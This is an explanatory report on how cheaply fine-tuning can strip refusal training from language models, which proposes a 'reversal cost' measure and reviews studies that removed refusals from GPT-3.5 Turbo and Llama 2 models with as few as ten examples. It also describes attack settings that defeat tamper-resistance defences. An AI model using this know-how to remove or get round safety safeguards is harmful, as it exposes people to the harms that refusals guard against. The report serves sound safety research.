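# The cost of undoing safety tuning as a measure of how deep alignment goes

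## How models are taught to refuse, and how that can be undone

Companies that build chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. This part of training is called safety tuning. Anyone able to train the model a little further can often make it comply again, and sometimes very little extra training is enough. Researchers have measured the amount in examples, training steps, computing time and money. Some of them take a small figure as a sign that safety tuning changed the model only superficially, though others might object.

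### From base model to assistant

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The result is called a base model.

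A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, also named Bush, but then gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

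Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers keep the next-token objective of pretraining but train the model only on conversations with good answers. Training from human preferences follows. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because preference training compares whole answers, it can also teach the model what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards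 one particular answer. More recent post-training adds a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming.

### What a refusal is

Safety tuning uses these same tools. Under OpenAI's published rules (2025), a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories of request that call for refusal or a "safe completion". The simplest kind of refusal is the hard refusal, a single sentence of apology. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to refuse this way. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model answers safety-related prompts that include the relevant written policy, and a judge discards the unsafe answers. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train a new model on the remaining prompts and answers, so that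 it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing when it should.

Yuan and colleagues wrote their paper because training models on the decision to refuse had worked unevenly. OpenAI's o3 refused a clearly malicious question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same technical details. For GPT-5, they therefore rewarded the content of the answer instead of the decision to refuse. Two reward models score the answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. The final reward is the product of the two scores, so a severely unsafe answer gets a reward of zero even if it is useful. A model trained this way may answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest an alternative. Refusals in current models are therefore often partial, which makes them harder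 to count.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning is any further training of a model that already works. Its supervised form needs a set of examples, each consisting of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions from the developer), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes the following sum over $m$ examples as small as possible:

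$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the starting weights and $p$ for the probability that the altered model gives to the target answer. The sum is the loss. A target answer with probability 1 adds nothing to it, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The formula doesn't depend on what the answers say, so the same formula describes safety tuning when the targets are refusals and harmful fine-tuning when they are compliant answers to harmful requests.

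No one can solve for the best $\Delta\theta$ directly, so training searches for it in small steps. The training program takes a few examples, called a batch, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and how steeply. Together these slopes are called the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one gradient step. A complete pass through the examples is an epoch. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned a base model into an assistant with 1,000 examples in batches of 32 over 15 epochs, or about 470 steps. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, a step taken on one example also alters its answers to questions outside the training set, which is why a few examples can change more than a few answers.

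Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. For example, to a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Training changes only the numbers in those two matrices, about 65,000 in total. The method's original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA needed up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights and a third of the memory, with results as good as full fine-tuning or better. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also lists LoRA as costing less and needing less data, but gives full fine-tuning the higher potential quality.

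### Who can fine-tune a model

Two groups of people can undo a model's refusal training by fine-tuning it. The first is anyone with a copy of the model's weights, who can train it on any data. For open-weight models, that means anyone who downloads the files and has the hardware. The developer cannot inspect the training data or take the files back. The second group is customers of a fine-tuning service. They upload examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and they get access to the result without seeing the weights. The company can screen the examples and refuse the job.

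Fine-tuning services have changed since the early experiments. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones from 6 January 2027. It also scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026, so nobody can now repeat that half of the study on the original model. Google still lets customers tune Gemini, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, which gives a sense of how much data an ordinary job requires. Meanwhile, renting hardware to train open-weight models has become easier. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service for models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, where the customer writes the training loop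 and calls one function to compute gradients and another to update the weights.

### How researchers score refusal

To test whether a safeguard survives further training, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after the training and compare the answers. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Reading every answer by hand soon becomes impractical, but searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" works badly. It misses refusals that politely change the subject, and it counts an answer as a refusal even if the model apologises and then provides everything requested. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a detector of this sort marked fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

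Researchers now usually grade answers with a judge model, a separate language model that receives the request, the answer and written criteria, and returns a label or a score. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and reported the share that got a 5, which they call the harmfulness rate. *Single Canonical Prompts* uses a judge that assesses separately whether the answer declined and whether it supplied harmful content of practical use. Separating the two is sensible after further training, which can damage a model so that it no longer refuses but also writes nothing useful.

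The result then depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge to count a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer. Safe completions need even finer criteria, because a judge that checked only for refusal would score GPT-5's general guidance as a failure. Yuan and colleagues label each answer safe or unsafe, then grade only the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1.

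Some papers check their labels by comparing judges with one another or with a human. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main judge with three others on 467 answers to harmful requests, and they agreed on 85 to 91% of them. Swapping the judge changed the final compliance rate by no more than 0.65 percentage points, though that rate was only 2 to 3%, which left little room for change. Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable the judges are. Two judges in *Single Canonical Prompts* agreed on 95.2% of their verdicts about unsafe compliance, but their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.67. Most answers were safe, so two judges that said "safe" nearly every time would have agreed nearly every time. The main judge agreed more closely with a human who labelled 185 answers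 blind, with a kappa of 0.92 on unsafe compliance in English and just over 0.8 in Chinese and in mixed-language text.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges fairly good at spotting explicit harm such as violence and generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Some researchers use more than one judge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two from different model families so that they are less likely to make the same errors. Such errors are tolerable when a model goes from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing, but they matter more when the claimed difference between two safeguards is only a few points.

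### The inference, and the hypothesis it supports

This report examines the inference that if safety tuning is easy to undo, it never changed the model deeply. Developers put thousands or even millions of data points into safety tuning. If ten examples can largely cancel the result, as Qi and colleagues reported, then the tuning seems not to have altered very much inside the model. Qi and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, writing that current methods "result in relatively surface-level changes to the model". Researchers can measure from outside how much effort it takes to undo the tuning, but they have to infer how far the tuning changed the model, because no one can measure that directly.

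People use this inference to support a more general view, which Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They first stated it as the claim that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. By alignment they meant all of post-training. In their view, a base model can already write in many styles, including that of a helpful assistant, and post-training selects one. They drew the testable corollary that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

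LIMA was made by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. On 300 test prompts, human raters found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. In a companion experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, up to sixteen times more data of the same kind brought no improvement. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal, and they taught it to refuse some harmful requests, but not reliably. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

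LIMA shows that a little fine-tuning can add a manner of responding, and harmful fine-tuning can remove one just as easily. The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain both. If the base model already contains helpful, cautious and compliant ways of answering, a little fine-tuning could select one and a little more could switch to another. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) distinguish three arguments for the hypothesis. The first, which they call the "data view", is that few examples are needed. The second is that LoRA trains under 1% of the weights, and the third is that a well-made prompt can sometimes achieve the same result with no training. They also complain that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined, which has let supporters and critics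 talk past each other.

Lambert, one of the critics, grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but says the gains show up on a narrow set of tests and often don't carry over to harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which he thinks is far from superficial. Post-training efforts have also grown. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used on pretraining, and Lambert expects the share to keep rising. His objection concerns abilities more than refusals, so someone could accept it and still think safety tuning is shallow.

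People who think current models are broadly aligned rely mostly on the models' behaviour, since they are helpful and usually refuse what they should. If the ease of undoing safety tuning shows that alignment is shallow, that behaviour is a thin layer over a base model that could as easily have been trained to behave differently, and good conduct in today's tests is weak evidence of conduct after the next round of training. If it doesn't show this, easy reversal is a serious security problem for anyone who releases weights, but no reason to think worse of the model as its developer serves it. The question also matters to people who doubt that current models are aligned. Easy reversal is one of the few quantitative arguments on their side, and if the number measures something other than depth, they will need other evidence.

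## Reversal cost: what is counted and in which unit

Papers on undoing refusal training report its cost in different units, and they disagree about when a model's safety tuning counts as undone. A common definition makes the figures comparable, or at least shows why they aren't. The reversal cost of a safety-tuned model is the lowest cost of any permitted procedure that brings its refusals below a chosen level while leaving its general abilities largely intact. For a model with weights $\theta$:

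$$R(\theta)=\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\{\text{cost}(A)\ :\ r(A(\theta))\le\rho\ \text{ and }\ u(A(\theta))\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,u(\theta)\}$$

Here $A$ is a procedure, such as a fine-tuning run, and $A(\theta)$ is the model it produces. The function $r$ gives the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses, and $u$ gives its score on a test of general ability. The minimum is defined only once a researcher has fixed the refusal level $\rho$, the tolerated loss of ability $\varepsilon$ and the class of permitted procedures $\mathcal{A}$.

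*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) set out much of this from the defender's side. It calls a model weakly resistant if an attacker needs at least a certain number of training steps to push its harmfulness over a threshold, and strongly resistant if no number of steps is enough. Its condition on ability applies to the defended model before any attack, whereas the one in the formula above applies to the model after the attack.

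### Choosing the three parameters

Researchers use very different thresholds for deciding when safety tuning has been undone. One threshold that *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests is the harmfulness of the original safety-tuned model, so that any increase counts. Qi and colleagues measured a starting harmfulness rate of 0.3% for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat, so a rate slightly above that would be enough. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead counts steps until the model scores above 60% on the harmful task. An attack could pass the first threshold almost immediately and still be far from the second.

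The utility constraint is meant to exclude models that stop refusing only because training has wrecked them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts an attack only if it lowers the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%.

The reversal cost depends most on which procedures count as ways to undo the tuning, and papers often leave this implicit. If prompts count, a single prompt that gets past the refusals brings the cost to zero training steps. If only supervised fine-tuning counts, as in the 2024 framework, reinforcement learning and direct edits to the weights are excluded, however few resources they need. Anyone with enough money can also train a new model that never refuses, but Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who could afford that, since the safeguards on a released model make no difference to such attackers.

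### Why every measured value is an upper bound

An experiment gives the cost of one procedure that worked, so the true minimum is at most that figure and may be well below it. Because nobody can try every procedure in a class, "reversal cost" in practice means the lowest cost found so far.

The measured reversal cost can depend heavily on a single training setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each gradient step shifts the weights. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model with no added defence on harmful examples. It took 293 steps on average to pass the 60% mark at their lowest learning rate, but 40 at a rate thirty times higher. With the same model and data, a paper that tried only the lowest rate would have overstated the reversal cost sevenfold.

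The error is larger for some defended models. In another experiment, the same researchers trained models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge or make it hard to relearn, and counted the steps until they scored above 60% on a test of that knowledge. A model defended with a method called RepNoise scored 47% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, which could reasonably have been reported as resistance to 500 steps of training. At five times that learning rate, the model passed 60% after 40 steps.

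This partly explains a gap that Hossain and colleagues describe. Papers that propose defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when outside researchers attack the same kind of defence, it withstands several hundred at best. Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack and kept the most damaging one that met the utility constraint. A search like this tightens the upper bound on reversal cost. The winning run may use little compute, but an attacker who didn't already know the right settings would have had to do the failed runs too, and papers rarely include those in the cost.

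The result also depends on how much fine-tuning the test allows. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that its defence withstood many harmful fine-tuning runs but weakened when training was longer or more aggressive, and concluded that the defence slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

A new kind of procedure can lower the bound far more than better settings can. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) devised a LoRA variant that can have as few as one trainable weight. The smallest possible standard LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million, which looked like a floor for this sort of training. With 13 trained weights, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same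 13 weights reached only 83%. The gain depends on the baseline, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88%. But the model also improved on harder tests, rising from 30% to 54.5% on a set of competition problems. An estimate of the number of weights needed, based on standard LoRA alone, would have been more than 100,000 times too high. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and it explicitly describes its counts as upper bounds.

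A lower bound would require a proof that no procedure in the class has a lower reversal cost. Rosati and colleagues have theory of this kind for a limited class. The number of steps that gradient-based training needs grows with the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the slope changes as the weights move. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites some of the weight matrices to make the curvature extreme without changing the model's outputs. At strong enough settings, every ordinary training run they tried broke down before the model learned the harmful task. They also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly with the added size. The bound therefore holds only against attackers who leave the architecture unchanged.

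### A curve instead of a number

The step at which refusal crosses a threshold leaves out how the model got there and what happened to its abilities on the way. A before-and-after comparison leaves out even more. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model that holds out for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, though the two may look identical at the end of the attack. They measure safety and capability at intervals during fine-tuning, multiply the two at each point, and add up the products over an attack of $T$ steps. They call the result the tamper resistance integral:

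$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The scores they report lie between 0 and 1, which implies that they divide the integral by $T$, so the TRI is an average over the attack. Suppose two models' capability stays at 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. If safety drops from 1 to 0 at step 400 in one model and at step 50 in the other, their TRIs are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both would score zero if they were tested only at step 500.

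Multiplying safety by capability at each step also prevents a misleading score. Suppose a model is safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. Its TRI is zero, because it was never both safe and capable at the same step.

Dahlgren and Muhamed compared eleven models. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence. The lowest score (0.145 in the ranking, 0.161 in the text) went to a version of Llama 3 8B trained specifically to resist tampering. This model kept an average safety of 0.917, so it would have looked like a success under a threshold on safety alone, but its average capability was only 0.144.

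The metric has limits as a measure of reversal cost. It defines "safety" as the error rate on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, so it measures knowledge, not refusal. A model could answer every harmful request and still score as safe if it got the biology wrong. The result also depends on the length of the attack. Over 50 steps the two imaginary models would score the same, because neither would have failed yet. Dahlgren and Muhamed took measurements only every 100 steps, which is too infrequent for studying refusal. An attack that uses a handful of examples can finish long before the first measurement. The curves are more informative than the integral, but for refusal they would need most of their points near the start.

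*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines reachability as how far a model can improve with a fixed training procedure, fixed information and a fixed budget. Reversal cost is instead the budget needed to reach a fixed result. A reader can get both measures from the whole curve of results against budget.

### Converting between units

For supervised fine-tuning, the number of steps follows from the number of examples $m$, the number of epochs $E$ and the batch size $b$:

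$$\text{steps}=\frac{m\times E}{b}$$

Training on ten examples for five epochs takes 5 steps at a batch size of 10 and 50 steps at a batch size of 1, so one paper could correctly report the attack as 5 steps and another as 50.

Unlike the number of steps, compute does not depend on the batch size. A common rule of thumb puts full fine-tuning at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If each example has 150 tokens, five passes through ten examples come to 7,500 tokens. On a model with 8 billion weights, that is about $3.6\times10^{14}$ operations, whether training takes 5 steps or 50. A modern data-centre GPU can do this in roughly a second, so loading the model would take longer than training it. At this scale, compute and money hardly measure anything about the safeguard. The dollar cost also falls whenever GPU rental rates do, even if the model stays the same.

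The number of examples alone doesn't determine the result either. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose to 23.6% with a batch size of 16, and to 16.1% with a batch size of 128, which takes an eighth as many steps on the same data. With a higher learning rate, the figures were 46.4% and 34.2%. Across eight runs on the same examples, with four batch sizes and two learning rates, the rate ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. The extra steps are probably part of the reason, but small batches also make each step noisier. Between batch sizes of 64 and 128, the harmfulness rate did not fall even though the number of steps halved.

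Dahlgren and Muhamed instead held the number of steps constant. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps with a batch size of 8 and again with a batch size of 4, which halved the number of examples. The TRI was 0.314 with the larger batch size and 0.292 with the smaller. For that model and kind of attack, the number of steps predicted the damage better than the amount of data. If a report of reversal cost gives the number of examples, epochs and batch size, a reader can calculate the number of steps, but those three figures can't be recovered from the number of steps alone.

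### Task complexity: counting in bits

None of these units covers a prompt, which involves no training, or an adapter that someone else has already trained, but a count in bits can cover both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed their measure, task complexity, to put arguments based on few examples, few weights and good prompts on one scale.

They define a task $T$ as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a scoring function that rates each output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the scoring function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The score of a program $P$ is its average rating over inputs drawn from the distribution. The complexity of the task at score $d$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score:

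$$C(T_d)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P)\ :\ \text{score}_T(P)\ge d\}$$

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems, it would have to include whatever it needed to know about English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use the weights $\theta$ of a given model for free:

$$C(T_d\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P)\ :\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge d\}$$

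$P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. The difference between the two lengths, $C(T_d)-C(T_d\mid\theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that need a long self-contained program need only a short one with access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff for "short", so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

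The conditional definition has the same form as reversal cost, with a required score in place of the refusal level. It also has the upper-bound problem in its strictest form. Task complexity generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which no algorithm can compute for every string. The length of any working program is only an upper bound on the complexity, because a shorter program may exist.

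To find short programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds:

| What the program stores | How they count its length | Where it gave the best results |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt, usually with a few solved examples | Compressed size of the prompt | Shortest programs |
| Training examples, on which the program fine-tunes the model before answering | Compressed size of the examples | Middle lengths |
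| Added weights from earlier training, such as a LoRA adapter | Number of weights times bits per weight | Longest programs |

The model itself does the compression. If it gives the next token probability $p$, a good code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode it, so a token with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits. The fine-tuning loss is the same quantity in different units.

Each program also needs a Python script, which adds between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. Standard software libraries aren't counted, and neither is the search for the program. If someone trains an adapter on hundreds of thousands of examples, only the finished adapter counts. Task complexity therefore measures how much information a person would have to hand over to adapt the model, regardless of how much work it took to find that information.

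The programs were very short. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%. At least 2,080 of those bits are script, which leaves at most about 2,300 for everything specific to mathematics. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with reference translations. The highest scores required longer programs, and on a test of instruction following the models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best results.

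The researchers then compared pretrained models with the same models after post-training. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on instruction following. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, scores on GSM8K levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. After post-training, both models did at least as well with short programs, and programs longer than 10,000 bits did almost no better. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training.

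This collapse complicates using the paper as evidence for shallow alignment. If a base model needs megabytes of extra information to do its best on a task and an assistant needs about a kilobyte, post-training has put something substantial into the weights, even if most of the underlying ability was already there. A behaviour can therefore have small conditional complexity, meaning that it is easy to reach from a given model, even when the training that produced that model did a lot.

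Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured no safety task, but they suggest using the information a model contains about an unsafe task to judge whether releasing its weights is risky. If that quantity is low, the weights make the task no easier. It is the difference between $C(T_d)$, the length of the self-contained program, and the conditional length $C(T_d\mid\theta)$. They acknowledge that $C(T_d)$ is difficult to estimate. The difference would also be a poor gauge of safety tuning. If the self-contained program runs to billions of bits, a safeguard that adds a few thousand bits to the conditional length barely changes the difference. The conditional length alone is more useful for refusal because, with a utility constraint added, $C(T_d\mid\theta)$ for the task of answering harmful requests is the reversal cost in bits.

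### A toy comparison in bits

The following example of such a count uses invented figures. Suppose an attacker removes a model's refusals with 10 harmful examples of 150 tokens each, and encoding them with the model takes 2 bits per token. The attack data come to 10 × 150 × 2 = 3,000 bits. If the developer's safety tuning used 100,000 examples of the same length, also at 2 bits per token, its data come to 30 million bits, or 10,000 times as much.

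The ratio shows that the attacker had to supply far less data than the developer did. It gives the same information as the example counts, because the 150 tokens and the 2 bits cancel out. It also doesn't show that the attack undid 30 million bits' worth of change in the model, since that figure is the size of the developer's dataset and the model may have absorbed only a small part of it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to separate the two. They add up the cost of encoding each training example with the model as it stood just before training on that example. From this they subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost with the finished model:

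$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of encoding answer $y_i$ to input $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights before that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average cost per new example after training. The excess description length is the information the model learned from the data that it can apply to new cases. If the answers are random, each one adds bits to the dataset, but the expected excess description length is zero because there is nothing general to learn.

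Suppose safety tuning lowers the loss per token evenly from 2 bits to 1.5 over the first 1,000 examples, and the other 99,000 bring no further improvement. The model has then absorbed 1,000 examples × 150 tokens × an average of 0.25 bits, or 37,500 bits. If the attack lowers the loss on its own kind of data by the same amount over 10 examples, the model absorbs 375 bits. For the same datasets, the ratio is 100 when counted in bits absorbed and 10,000 when counted in examples. Donoway and colleagues show that the number of bits absorbed varies with the training algorithm, so it isn't a fixed property of the model either.

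Morris and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward, each sampled answer provides at most one bit of useful information, however long the answer is. If the developer had taught refusal by grading 100,000 sampled answers as acceptable or not, those grades would have provided at most 100,000 bits, about 33 times the attacker's 3,000 bits.

The attacker's figure is just as uncertain. It omits the script, which took thousands of bits by itself in the experiments on task complexity, and it is an upper bound, because fewer or more predictable examples might have worked. Donoway and colleagues describe how a single example can greatly reduce a learner's uncertainty. If a learner is unsure which of 1,024 rules applies and one example is consistent with only one of them, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if its label is only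 yes or no. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. A small attacker's count is therefore good evidence that the safety-tuned model could still produce the harmful answers, but it does not show how much the safety tuning changed.

A more informative comparison would keep the task the same and change the model, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did for mathematics. It would compare the length of the shortest program that makes the safety-tuned model answer harmful requests with the length of the shortest that does the same for its base model. The base model would also need a program, because it doesn't reliably answer requests of any kind. The difference between the two lengths would estimate how many bits safety tuning had added to the program required. Because both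 lengths are upper bounds, that estimate could be too high or too low.

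## How little it has taken to remove refusal

The best-known measurements of how much fine-tuning it takes to undo safety tuning date from 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then tested each model on 330 requests that were not in the training data. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate, the share of answers with the worst possible score, from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the run. Using more examples made little difference, with a rate of 87.0% for 50 and 91.8% for 100. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took five gradient steps. It reached 80.3% with 50 examples and 80.0% with 100.

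Whether ten examples undid Llama's safety tuning depends on the harmfulness rate used as the threshold. At 80%, the measured requirement is ten examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50 for Llama. This difference is weak evidence about which company had trained its model better, because the fine-tuning runs also differed. OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of epochs, whereas Qi and colleagues set the batch size and learning rate for Llama themselves. Their main results also don't include a test of general ability. That would matter more if they had only counted refusals, but a model whose answers to nine out of ten unfamiliar requests receive the highest harmfulness score is very unlikely to be badly damaged.

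The examples didn't have to be harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote another ten that contained no harmful content, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from zero to 7.3% after three epochs on this set, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama's was 54.2% after three epochs and peaked at 72.1% after five.

Qi and colleagues are right that the datasets used for safety tuning are far larger than those used to remove refusal, but the two serve different purposes. A developer has to teach a model to refuse some requests and still answer the rest, including harmless ones that look suspicious. An attacker who wants the model to answer everything doesn't need to teach it that distinction.

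### Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusal

Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama's rose from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, slightly less than with Alpaca under the same settings. It rose from zero to 18.8% when they trained Llama to answer questions about images.

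Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of refusal. The model may partly forget its safety tuning as its weights change to fit new data, a common problem known as catastrophic forgetting, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. The researchers think the safety data may have covered some subjects better than others. Training for more epochs didn't necessarily make the model more harmful, probably because overfitting also made it worse at answering.

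These models still avoided the worst score on most harmful requests, so by most thresholds ordinary training had weakened their safety tuning without reversing it. Data designed to remove refusal can have a larger effect. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that training on such data cut safety scores by more than 60% on average across the models tested. Plain fine-tuning on harmless data did not have the same effect, so the result depended on how the samples were constructed.

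Including refusals in the fine-tuning data reduces the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 500 refusals to the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 brought no further improvement. In both cases the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning. The number of harmful examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else was in the dataset.

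### Larger and commercial models

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights, which was then the most capable that anyone could download. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned one refused five. Even after they added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data, it refused only 1.9% of the total.

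The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 0.82 to 0.83. A person read all 886 answers to catch refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed. This check makes the fall in refusals convincing, but a count of refusals doesn't show whether the answers would help someone with bad intentions.

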